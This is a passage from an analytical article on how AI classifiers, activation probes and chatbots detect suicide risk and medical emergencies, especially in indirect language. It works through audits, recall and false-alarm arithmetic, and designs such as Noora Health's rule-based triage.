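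The endpoint beat every prompted model on this question. The last row shows the score for putting every post in the upper two levels, which is 0.787. It isn't in the paper but follows from its counts, since 335 of the 516 posts belong in those levels. A model that recognized all 335 serious posts would score at least 0.787, no matter how many of the other posts it rated too high. GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5 scored lower, so both must have rated some serious posts as mild.

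The two kinds of system erred in different directions. The endpoint put 69 of the 123 posts about active ideation, and 21 of the 54 about passive ideation, in the top level. That could wear out human reviewers, but it wouldn't leave anyone unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Flash put only 94 of the 212 most serious posts in the top level, even with instructions to choose the higher level when in doubt. Most of its errors were by a single level, which still matters if the top level triggers an emergency response and the next one doesn't.

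Passive ideation was the hardest level for every method. The endpoint and the prompted models had F1 scores between about 0.15 and 0.32 on it, and two simpler classifiers based on word counts never chose it. This level is the closest to indirect language, so the low scores are consistent with classifiers handling hints badly. But they don't show that classifiers miss the hints, because rating a wish not to exist as an imminent attempt lowers the score just as much as rating it harmless. With only 54 such posts, a few different answers would change the score noticeably. Krishnan and colleagues also note that trained professionals may disagree about where distress ends and passive ideation begins.

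### A hidden result about misses

The study's second test comes closer to measuring detection. A clinician wrote short statements, and the researchers used 405 of them. Of these, 180 expressed ordinary feelings, including sadness and anger, without referring to suicide. Another 90 expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan, and 135 involved a plan, a method or preparations.

The endpoint's F1 for recognizing those 135 was only 0.40 to 0.43. Krishnan and colleagues blame this on false alarms, but false alarms can't be the whole explanation. A system that put all 405 statements in the upper two levels would get

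F1 = 2 × 135 / (405 + 135) = 0.50

The endpoint did worse than that, so it must have missed some of the serious statements as well. Even if it raised every possible false alarm, an F1 of 0.43 means that it rated about 24 of the 135 (18%) as low-risk. With fewer false alarms, it would have missed more. These were clear single sentences about plans or preparations, so indirect wording doesn't explain the misses. The researchers' cut-offs might, because a statement could score fairly high and still fall just below them.

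The clinician wrote another 45 deliberately ambiguous statements, which the researchers left out because nobody could assign them to a level from the sentence alone. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of grading, but it removed the statements most like those a benign user might write when hinting at suicidal thoughts.

### What the clinical prompt adds

Krishnan and colleagues attribute the prompted models' advantage in grading to Kim's expertise, and some evidence supports this. Larger and newer models did no better with the same prompt, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from raw ability. Three versions of the prompt for Gemini gave macro F1 scores within about 0.02 of each other, so the exact wording mattered little.

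However, all three versions contained clinical guidance. The researchers didn't test the same models with a plain prompt that named the four levels without defining them. The comparison with the endpoint therefore can't separate the effect of the clinical definitions from the effect of using a general language model instead of a moderation model. The researchers acknowledge this and say they would add that test first.

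Kim also wrote the rating scale, the prompt and all 516 labels. He wrote the scale and prompt before labeling any posts, so he couldn't adjust the prompt to fit his labels. But a model that follows Kim's prompt will tend to agree with Kim, whether or not other psychiatrists would. Two colleagues from his department independently rated 20 of the posts and never differed from him by more than one level. This is encouraging, although 20 posts are too few to show how well psychiatrists agree about passive ideation.

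Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason before answering lowered its macro F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435 but raised its accuracy on the short statements from 72.1% to 76.5%. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that reasoning helps with a short, ambiguous sentence but leads the model away from the definitions in a long, rambling post. If they are right, the best setup for a chatbot may depend on how much its users tend to write.

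### What the Ash audit found in real use

The Ash audit avoids the problem of artificial posts by using 20,000 conversations from real users, and the classifier it tested had also learned from real use. A fast model tuned for high recall first picks out messages that might indicate risk, and a slower language model then checks them. If the second model confirms the risk, the system shows the user a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns, but it does neither when the classifier misses a message.

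Stamatis and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes Ash, took half of the conversations from September 2025 and half from December. A second language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In September, one positive result out of four was enough to flag a conversation. That produced more work than the clinicians could handle, so the December rule required three.

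| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Real risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 |
| Highest possible recall of the classifier | 87% | 82% |

For the two months combined, the highest possible recall is 456 / (456 + 80), the 85% given earlier. The true figure is almost certainly lower. Clinicians didn't review the 456 conversations the classifier caught, and some were probably false alarms. Any real case that both the judge and the classifier missed would also lower it.

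The random sample of 600 conversations allows an estimate of how much lower recall might be. Clinicians found real risk in six of them, all among the 11 that the judge had flagged under the December rule. The "100% sensitivity" in the study's abstract refers to this result for the judge, not to Ash's classifier.

If six in 11 is typical, about 122 of the 224 conversations flagged in December involved real risk. The classifier missed 35 of those, so its recall was about 71%. A second estimate uses the share of all conversations that involved real risk, which was six in 600, or 1%. At that rate, about 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved real risk. The classifier missed at least 80 of them, so its recall was at most about 60%.

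Both estimates are very rough because they depend on the same six conversations. But even at the favorable end of the 95% confidence interval, each is about 81%. The classifier probably missed more than the 15% that the simple calculation suggests, and may have missed a third or more.

The audit doesn't report how many of the 80 missed conversations used indirect language. The user with the private code of shapes and colors is one clear example, but other misses may have been quite direct. The audit therefore gives only an overall miss rate for real conversations. Separate rates for direct and indirect language are available here only for the artificial conversations in the test sets.

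### How reassuring is the chatbot's backup?

Ash's conversational model offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. How to count the other three is a matter of judgment. In one, the user wrote the ambiguous abbreviation "SH" at the very end. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline until two sessions later. In the third, the chatbot talked a user through an urge to self-harm without offering resources, though the user had received them a week earlier. The user later thanked the chatbot in feedback and said the urge had passed.

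Stamatis and colleagues took the stricter approach and counted all three as failures. A human counselor might have handled at least the last one similarly.

They also estimate that the system as a whole fails in at most 0.5% of conversations. The clinicians found no complete failures in 600 conversations. Under the "rule of three", if something never happens in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/600, or 0.5%.

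The figure is small partly because only about 1% of conversations involved real risk. For a person at risk, the failure rate within those conversations is what matters. The sample contained six of them, and Ash offered resources in all six, but with so few cases the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 54% to 100%. The 77 successes out of 80 are stronger evidence that the backup works, at least for conversations in which the judge also detected the risk.

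The audit included only conversations with at least three messages, so it left out users who wrote one message, got one reply and gave up. In those conversations the system has only one chance to recognize the risk, and a short hint is probably harder to interpret than a long conversation.

### What a count of detected users leaves out

To calculate recall, a company has to look for the cases its classifier missed, as the makers of Ash did. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week counts only the cases it found. According to Krishnan and colleagues, the figure also covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, so it would exclude a user who writes only "I wish I wasn't here" even if OpenAI's systems recognized the message correctly.

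Trends in such a figure are therefore hard to interpret. A rise next year could mean that more users are in danger, that ChatGPT has more users, that people are writing more openly, or that detection has improved. California's law on companion chatbots will require annual reports from July 2027, but a report that gives only the number of users a company referred to crisis services would be just as hard to interpret. An audit of a random sample, including conversations that no system flagged, would show how many people the classifier had missed. If about 1% of conversations involve real risk, as in the Ash sample, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find 100 real cases.

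## Why do classifiers miss indirect language?

An audit can count a classifier's misses without explaining them. The classifier may react to particular words, or its designers may have trained it on easy examples or built it for a different task. It may also receive only one message of a long conversation, or the user may never have mentioned the fact that makes the request urgent. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others, and some of the best evidence comes from tests of chatbots' replies, not of classifiers.

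### Learned cue words

The simplest trained classifier gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose a medical classifier has learned five weights from labeled examples and flags any message that scores above 2.

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| emergency | +3 |
| severe | +2 |
| pain | +1 |
| chest | +1 |
| minor | −2 |

Two people with the same crushing pressure in the chest write to the service.

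| Message | Calculation | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Severe chest pain. Is this an emergency?" | 2 + 1 + 1 + 3 | 7 | Yes |
| "It's like an elephant is sitting on my chest. Probably something minor?" | 1 − 2 | −1 | No |

The word "elephant" has no weight because it never appeared in the training examples, and "minor" lowers the second message's score even though its writer was only guessing. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a message with none of the five words scores 0, so any threshold low enough to catch the second message would also flag a request for a pancake recipe.

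McKenzie and colleagues found both kinds of error in a much more sophisticated detector. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but the rating changed when they removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes made it less reliable even when the situation was serious. These are individual examples and don't show how often such errors happen.

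In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained similar detectors on social media posts. The self-harm posts the detectors missed mostly used figurative language or referred to news, legal matters or pop culture. The false alarms were mostly advocacy posts, content warnings and accounts of someone else's crisis, which use many of the same words as posts by people in crisis.

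AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen self-harm post higher than a randomly chosen other post (0.5 is guessing). It was between 0.70 and 0.82 on a dataset with many figurative posts and between 0.92 and 0.97 on one with cleaner labels. The datasets differ in other ways too, so figurative language may explain only part of the gap. The language models were also tiny by current standards.

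Word lists and simple classifiers clearly miss many indirect posts because they rely on cue words. This explanation is weaker for large models. McKenzie and colleagues' detector must have used more than vocabulary, because it did far better on new data than a classifier based on word statistics. With two of the three prompts that Song and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini caught a larger share of indirect posts than of direct ones, so it can't have relied mainly on the obvious words.

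### Probes and clear-cut examples

The detector that McKenzie and colleagues built is a probe. When a language model processes a message, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Llama 3.3, the model they used, the list has 8,192 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives a score for each token. It then combines the token scores into one number, *f*, and converts that into a probability:

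p(high-stakes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

This resembles the toy classifier, but a token's activations also reflect the words before it. "Minor" can therefore get different scores in different sentences.

There are several ways to combine the scores. For a message with *S* tokens, where θ is the list of weights and a₁ to a_S are the tokens' activations, two of them are

mean: f = (θ·a₁ + … + θ·a_S) / S

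maximum: f = the largest of θ·a₁, …, θ·a_S

The choice matters for indirect language, as three invented messages of ten tokens each show.

| Token scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| One alarming phrase in small talk: one token at 6, nine at −1 | −0.3 | 6 |
| Mild worry throughout: ten tokens at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless: one token at 1, nine at −1 | −0.8 | 1 |

The mean dilutes the single alarming phrase, so the first message gets a probability of only 43%. The maximum catches that phrase but can't distinguish the second message from the third. One misleading word, such as "emergency" in a question about exit doors, would also raise the maximum sharply.

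In the experiments, averaging across tokens usually worked better than taking the maximum. The probe the researchers chose as best uses a weighted average and learns which tokens should count most. Taking the maximum worked nearly as well on conversations between doctors and patients, perhaps because the stakes there depended on specific words.

The training data may matter more than the formula. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 8,000 examples. Its first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they had it invent pairs of situations first, then write messages for each in different tones, lengths, styles and languages. They also removed examples dominated by giveaway words. A classifier that only counts words labels 88.9% of the training data correctly. "Crisis" and "emergency" are among the best signs of high stakes, and "simple" is among the best signs of low stakes.

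GPT-4o also rated the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. The researchers dropped examples with middling stakes (4 to 7) or low confidence. This is reasonable for getting clean training labels, but they filtered the six test datasets the same way.

The measured recall is probably too optimistic for indirect messages, because a sensible rater would give an ambiguous hint such as "I don't want to be around any more" a middling score or low confidence, and it would drop out of the test. If GPT-4o confidently mistook a hint for a harmless remark, the message would stay in the test with the wrong label, and a probe that missed it would be marked correct.

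For example, suppose that 60 of 100 urgent messages are direct and 40 are indirect, and that a probe catches 48 of the direct ones and 8 of the indirect ones. Its true recall is 56%. If the filter removes 35 of the indirect messages and the probe catches one of the five that remain, the test gives

(48 + 1) / (60 + 5) = 75%

The researchers checked GPT-4o's labels by hand on a sample from each dataset and agreed with 87% of them. But they took the samples after filtering, so the check doesn't cover the messages that the filter removed.

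Even on these easier tests, at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model baseline caught only 55%. Probes did especially badly on social media posts about mental health, where nearly every other method beat them, and the researchers don't know why.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes newer probes that use moving averages or more elaborate features of the activations. These may combine the evidence in a message better, but they can't make up for examples missing from the data. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) include figurative posts, but they report AUROC instead of recall at a fixed false positive rate, so their results don't update the 43% figure.

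The filter almost certainly removed some indirect messages, but its effect on recall is unknown. Measuring it would require experts to label the discarded messages, ideally with more information about the people who wrote them.

### Judging the text or judging the writer

Platforms wrote content rules to decide which text to allow. Triage is about whether the writer needs help, so a text can break the rules without signaling a need for help, or the reverse. A graphic suicide scene in a novel may break a content rule even though the novelist is fine. "These days I think I am a burden on society," an example from *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), breaks no rule, but a clinician would recognize in it one of the two beliefs that Joiner's theory connects with the wish to die (the other is that one doesn't belong). Krishnan and colleagues likewise warn against treating the harmfulness of a text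 and the risk to its author as the same thing.

A better model will still miss indirect language if it applies the wrong rule. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", and said it was adjusting the thresholds. That can help when a text comes close to breaking a rule, but it won't do much for a remark about being a burden, which may score near zero in every category.

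The law may also encourage developers to focus on explicit statements. New York and California require companion chatbots to respond to expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, point out that these requirements leave out distress that emerges indirectly and gradually. They suggest that developers concentrate on explicit statements partly because responses to them are easier to write into a policy, test and defend. This is plausible, but their experiment wasn't designed to test it.

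The argument that content rules are the wrong tool for triage is convincing, but researchers have hardly measured how many misses these rules cause. The cleanest test would have one model judge each indirect message twice, once by applying a content rule and once by answering a question about the writer's risk.

### One message at a time

A moderation endpoint usually scores each message separately, although the warning signs may be spread over a conversation. Suppose that 1% of users are at risk, and that each of five remarks, such as one about sleeping badly, is three times as common among people at risk as among others. If the remarks are independent, the odds that the user is at risk after *n* of them are

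odds = (1 / 99) × 3ⁿ

One remark raises the probability from 1% to about 3%, and five would raise it to 71% if they were independent. A classifier that scores each message separately would estimate 3% five times. The remarks overlap, since people who sleep badly often eat badly too, so the combined probability would be lower than 71%, but it could still be far above 3%.

Peart and colleagues ran a similar test on chatbots. Working with three mental health support workers in London, they wrote a 21-turn conversation about everyday tasks such as cooking and replying to a friend. The user also gave five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, none meant to be a crisis by itself. One version put all five in the last message, and the other spread them out, one every fifth turn. Two of the support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond, and the researchers used the lower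 standard when the two disagreed.

| | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | Suggested support at all, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

The support workers hardly lowered their own expectations when the signs were spread out. One of them accepted a weaker response in one of the nine scenarios, and the other never did.

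All six models had access to the whole conversation, so missing messages can't explain why they did worse. A classifier given only the last message might receive just "sorry slow, not sleeping well". Catching such cases therefore requires the full conversation, but that may not be enough.

The size of the drop is less certain. The researchers graded only the reply to the last message, so a model that had urged the user to see a doctor five turns earlier got no credit. They also ran the models without the system prompts and separate safety classifiers that real products use. Four of the models often fell short even when all five signs appeared together, so the spacing of the signs wasn't the only problem. Those models may respond mainly to explicit crises, which would fit the idea that developers trained them for a different target.

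Peart and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on suicide risk by Liu and colleagues. Three assistants responded appropriately in 41.7% of cases when they received messages separately, 50.0% when they received them as a conversation, and 87.5% when they received them all in one prompt. But that prompt also told the assistants to consider all the earlier statements. Sending the messages as a conversation raised the rate by only about eight points, so the instruction may explain much of the larger increase.

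More context can even make detection worse. In another study that Peart and colleagues cite, models recognized suicidal thoughts less reliably the later they appeared in a long conversation. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a chat grows. In 2026, OpenAI reported that training ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the starting rate, so this could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

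*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) examined 705 conversations and found that signs of risk in a chatbot's replies tended to recur from one turn to the next. Reviewers who read each reply on its own would miss that pattern.

People make similar mistakes. Research cited by Peart and colleagues covered 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk. Many had known risk factors, such as earlier self-harm. Staff might still have misjudged the risk if they had considered everything together, because many people with the same risk factors never attempt suicide.

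### Facts that aren't in the message

A classifier that reads only the text has to give identical messages the same score. If 50 people write only that they feel dizzy, and one of them is having a stroke, the classifier can either flag all 50, with a precision of 2%, or flag none and miss the stroke.

Missing information certainly causes misses, but how many is harder to say. People leave things out even when they see a doctor in person. Peart and colleagues cite a study of 35 consultations in British general practices in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. The patients often left out their worries about a possible diagnosis and facts about their social circumstances. Some users in the Oxford trial likewise left out facts that the chatbot needed.

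The words of a message may be only a small part of what a clinician needs to assess suicide risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* calls past behavior, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, the strongest predictor, and access to means also raises the risk. A user who writes "I wish I wasn't here" may mention neither, so a model can interpret the hint correctly without having enough information to judge how much danger the person is in.

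Newer models also struggle to recognize when they lack enough information. *PSEBench* (2026) tested them on classifying reports of patient safety incidents as reportable or not. GPT-5.5 was right on 97.8% of complete cases but only 66.5% of uncertain ones. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small medical model, wrongly called 230 of the 257 uncertain cases reportable. If a triage classifier did the same with vague messages, it would rarely miss an emergency but would raise many false alarms. Incident reports are very different from patients' messages, so the percentages may not apply to triage.

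*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) raises the related concern that a model may list a dangerous diagnosis as a possibility and then fail to ask about the one symptom that would settle it. The information is then missing partly because the model didn't ask for it.

### Don't language models already understand hints?

Some evidence supports the objection that much of this may apply only to older classifiers, because large language models are good at indirect speech. Ash's conversational model correctly interpreted its user's private code, and newer models seem to do better on difficult hints. In 15-turn simulations cited by Peart and colleagues, where the signs of suicide risk depended on cultural knowledge, GPT-4o referred to the risk in 8.3% of its responses and GPT-5 in 41.7%.

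Even when the chatbot is capable, many products still use a small classifier or an old moderation endpoint to decide what to flag. A model can also understand a message and label it wrongly. One model studied by Khullar and colleagues correctly interpreted romanized Hindi messages but misjudged their urgency.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap between understanding and action in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave 400 medical cases, 144 of them hazardous, to Qwen 2.5, an older 7-billion-parameter model. Its replies flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), yet a probe on the model's activations distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call this a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output.

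The real gap is probably much smaller. AUROC and recall measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give a meaningful number. The researchers also used a keyword list to decide whether a reply had flagged a hazard, and a better list raised Qwen's recall to 73%.

The mix of cases is another problem. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognized only who had written the text would flag 92% of the hazards and correctly pass 73% of the harmless cases. Its AUROC would be

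(0.92 + 0.73) / 2 ≈ 0.83

The actual probe did better than that, so it probably also detected something about danger, but 0.982 overstates how much Qwen understood.

Basu and colleagues then altered the activations to test whether the information would affect Qwen's replies. Adjusting 20 features associated with hazards didn't correct any of the 79 misses. The most successful method corrected 19 of them but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Qwen may have represented the danger without using it in its replies. But adjusting the 20 features could also have failed because they reflected the physician's writing style.

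The gap was smaller in a test of newer models. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examined decisions about cancer care and found that in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, a model's reasoning mentioned the correct next step but its final decision didn't follow it. Even these figures may be too high, because a model's reasoning can mention an option without identifying it as the right one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to some action more readily, often the wrong one, and not because it used its knowledge better.

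## What would catch more of these cases, and at what cost?

The easiest remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold for flagging a message, which requires no new model or training data. But urgent messages are rare, so even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than real cases.

### Lowering the threshold

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 1,500 are urgent. The share, 0.15%, comes from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of active ChatGPT users whose messages explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, as reported by Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*. It counts users, not conversations, and leaves out hints and medical emergencies, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale. Suppose also that the classifier performs like the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested, with 43% recall at a false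 positive rate of 1%. Then

caught = 1,500 × 0.43 = 645

missed = 1,500 − 645 = 855

wrongly flagged = 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

precision = 645 / (645 + 9,985) ≈ 6%

The table adds two looser thresholds. Their rates are invented, although McKenzie and colleagues report much better recall at false positive rates of 20% to 40%.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
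|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 43% | 1% | 645 | 855 | 9,985 | 6.1% |
| Hypothetical | 60% | 5% | 900 | 600 | 49,925 | 1.8% |
| Hypothetical | 80% | 20% | 1,200 | 300 | 199,700 | 0.6% |

The number of false alarms for each additional urgent conversation caught rises from about 157 between the first and second rows to about 499 between the second and third.

Whether that many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag does. If it shows a helpline banner, 499 needless banners might be acceptable to reach one more person in danger, though users who see the banner in every fifth conversation will probably stop noticing it. If it sends the conversation to a nurse, nurses would have to read the 200,900 conversations flagged in the third row, and no health service could keep up.

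### What false alarms cost

Some false alarms come from strong words used loosely. The training data for the probe includes a complaint about friends who can't agree on a restaurant while everyone "waits in agony". It is labeled low-stakes so that the probe learns not to react to the word "agony" alone. Other false alarms come from misreading who has the symptom. A woman in her fifth month of pregnancy asked Noora Health's service what to do about swelling on her baby's lungs. The software extracted "breathing difficulty" as the mother's symptom and flagged an emergency.

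At Noora, false alarms from the first triage system became a bottleneck. Jagga and colleagues add that needless escalation makes patients anxious and burdens already overstretched public hospitals. Krishnan and colleagues say that treating every disclosure of suicide risk as an emergency exhausts crisis services and subjects low-risk people to unnecessary escalation. Reviewers may also start to discount the flags, as dispatchers in Copenhagen apparently did with their alerts, though none of this evidence measures fatigue directly.

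More worryingly, people may learn from false alarms to keep quiet. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and respondents reported doing so to avoid stigma or burdening other people. A flag that brings in another person removes that advantage. Such users might understandably say less next time, but the survey didn't test this.

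The closest data come from *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), a study of Sona, a wellness chatbot where a flag leads to a phone call from a clinician. In the first of two groups, clinicians never reached 56 of the people who had triggered an alert. Of those, 48 talked to the chatbot again, and 17 were still active a month later. In the second group, 55 of 99 unreached people talked to it again. So an alert and some missed calls don't drive everyone away. But the study had no comparison group, people often drop out of app studies, and someone can keep using a chatbot without ever mentioning suicide to it again.

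The chatbot's manner can also discourage people. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that after seven turns, a model was 16% as likely to invite the user to keep talking as on the first turn. According to the study, this withdrawal could stigmatize someone who was looking for a safe place to talk.

Even a generic message may cause harm. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*, a secondary analysis of a randomized trial, found no link between feedback and misdiagnosis, mistreatment or worsening depression, but it could not rule out that untailored feedback increases suicidal thoughts. Feedback on a depression score differs from a helpline banner, so this is a reason to test banners rather than remove them.

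### Two-stage screening

A loose threshold is much easier to live with if its flags go to a better judge before they reach a person. If the second stage reviews only what the first stage passes on, then

overall recall = recall of stage 1 × recall of stage 2

overall false positive rate = rate of stage 1 × rate of stage 2

If the judge flags 90% of the urgent conversations it receives and 2% of the others, the system would catch 1,080 urgent conversations at the loosest threshold in the table and raise 3,994 false alarms, for a precision of 21%. This is better than the single probe on both counts.

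These rates are also invented, and the judge's are probably optimistic because the filter has already removed the easy cases. Of the 420 urgent conversations that the system still misses, the filter drops 300 before they reach the judge. A filter that uses little compute is likely to drop hints that contain no alarming words, so designers should measure its recall on indirect language separately.

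McKenzie and colleagues built such a system. Their probe scores every message with almost no extra computation, since it reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed. The system ranks the messages by score, has a language model score those closest to the middle of the ranking, and averages the two scores. For the same amount of computation, this combination beat either method alone.

However, half of their test messages were high-stakes, so the doubtful cases fell in the middle of the ranking. In the example above, only 0.15% of conversations are urgent, so the doubtful cases would be near the top and the middle would consist of ordinary chats, such as requests for recipes. A company that copied the method without changing which part of the ranking goes to the judge would pay to have those ordinary chats reviewed.

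Smaller services may not need the cheap filter. Noora's current system costs 0.093 cents per message, excluding translation. At that price, a language model could read a million short messages for about $930, or the 50,000 Noora receives each month for less than $50. Long conversations cost more, and the filter clearly matters at ChatGPT's scale.

Instead of using a separate classifier, Sona has Claude Opus 4.7 read the full transcript after each conversation and decide whether to alert a clinician. On a public benchmark, it flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 harmless ones. That is an excellent result, but the comparison left out conversations between those two extremes, where most indirect language would fall. The false positive rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 2.3%, or about 2,000 to 23,000 false alarms in a million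 harmless conversations. Because the check runs after the conversation, it can't improve what the chatbot says during it.

### Noora Health's rules

Noora's first system gave a language model each message with a list of danger signs and asked whether the message described an emergency. The model had to interpret the patient's message and make the clinical decision in one step. Staff could diagnose its errors only by reading its reasoning, one message at a time. Any change to the prompt could cause errors elsewhere, so each change required a full new evaluation.

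In the replacement, TRACE, the model only looks for context and for symptoms on the clinicians' list of 745 phrasings. The decision then follows 231 rules that clinicians wrote. For 141 of the rules, a listed symptom such as a seizure is enough. The other 90 also require a second symptom or a particular context. For example, burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever, and reduced movement of the baby is an emergency only from the second trimester.

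Jagga and colleagues compared four versions on 427 test messages, 147 of them emergencies. All four used the same language model and the same English translations. The counts below follow from their reported recall and precision.

| Version | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the list of danger signs | 83 | 44 | 0.565 | 0.654 |
| Model with the clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 | 0.837 | 0.586 |
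| TRACE, extracting symptoms only | 119 | 71 | 0.810 | 0.626 |
| TRACE, extracting symptoms and context | 119 | 73 | 0.810 | 0.620 |

The second row is the most informative. Giving the model the rules instead of the list, and changing nothing else, raised the number of emergencies it caught from 83 to 123. Its ability to interpret Hindi and euphemism was the same as before, so much of the earlier failure evidently came from lacking the Noora clinicians' criteria for an emergency rather than from misreading the messages. Clinical definitions in a prompt seem to have helped in a similar way when Krishnan and colleagues graded suicide risk.

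Part of the gain may have come from the rules naming specific symptoms for the model to look for. Noora's clinicians also wrote the rules and labeled the test messages, so part of the gain is closer agreement with Noora's protocol. Noora needs that agreement, but a service that defines emergencies differently shouldn't expect the same gain from the same rules.

Catching the 40 extra emergencies produced 43 extra false alarms, a far better ratio than any in the threshold example. But emergencies made up a third of the test messages, and where they are rarer, each extra one caught would bring more false alarms.

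TRACE was no more accurate than the same model with the rules in its prompt, and it costs about one and a half times as much. Noora chose it because staff can trace each mistake to a particular step. Adding "overdue" as a symptom, with a rule to match, would fix the case of the woman who was past her delivery date. Widening a rule that covered only high-risk patients would fix the case of the woman with a blood pressure of 167. Clinicians can change a rule without touching the prompt or repeating the evaluation. This suits indirect language, since patients will always come up with phrasings that nobody listed, but somebody has to notice a miss before the rules can be fixed.

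Since June 2026, TRACE has triaged 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535 of them (18.7%). Clinicians have added 48 rules. Nurses marked about 5,100 of the flags (17.8%) as needless and didn't report more missed emergencies than before.

These figures depend on nurses correcting the software while they work. The nurses also answer unflagged messages, so they have a chance to spot urgent ones the software missed, unlike staff at most services. But a busy nurse may read a message less carefully when the software has labeled it routine. Noora hasn't yet checked how accurate the corrections are but is setting up a process to do so.

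The nurses' low count of false alarms is at least partly believable. In the test, TRACE wrongly flagged 73 of 280 non-emergencies, or 26%. At that rate, it would flag at least 26% of all messages in daily use, but it flags only 18.7%. Either everyday messages are easier than the test messages or the rules have improved since. The recall of 0.810 may also be different in daily use, and nobody knows whether it would be higher or lower. Noora plans a randomized trial of the whole chatbot service, which should show whether the service improves patients' health.

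### Asking for what is missing

When the user has left out the urgent fact, the system has to ask for it.

The largest test of this is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study run inside the Fitbit app. It randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead, much as an ordinary chatbot does. Two worked through the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the problem began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included a diagnosis the participant had received from a health professional.

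All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led one, by a reported 27.57% on average. The versions with standard questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own reached 72.1%, a difference that could be chance. The user-led version was right about 47% of the time if the 27.57% is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is a relative increase. The gain is large either way, and it came from asking questions rather than from a better model.

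The study measured diagnosis, so it doesn't show how many emergencies the questions would have uncovered. About 40,000 people enrolled and roughly a third of them completed a conversation, but clinicians could check accuracy for only 517 participants. The comparison counts only people who stayed, so if the long interviews put off more people than the free chat did, the results make the interviews look better than they were. A frightened person with chest pressure may not have the patience for six rounds of questions, and a service that asks them all before saying "call an ambulance" makes things worse by delaying help.

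Software can ask about symptoms more thoroughly than clinicians do. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) compared 25 interviews by a chatbot with 25 matching interviews by clinicians, covering 21 important symptoms. The chatbot failed to raise the typical symptom in 13.0% of its interviews, compared with 30.4% for the clinicians. Unclear answers were about equally common with both, so asking about a symptom doesn't guarantee a usable reply.

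Nor do questions remove all misses, since Verily's assistant interviewed its simulated patients and still under-triaged 6.9% of the urgent cases.

### Asking directly about suicidal thoughts

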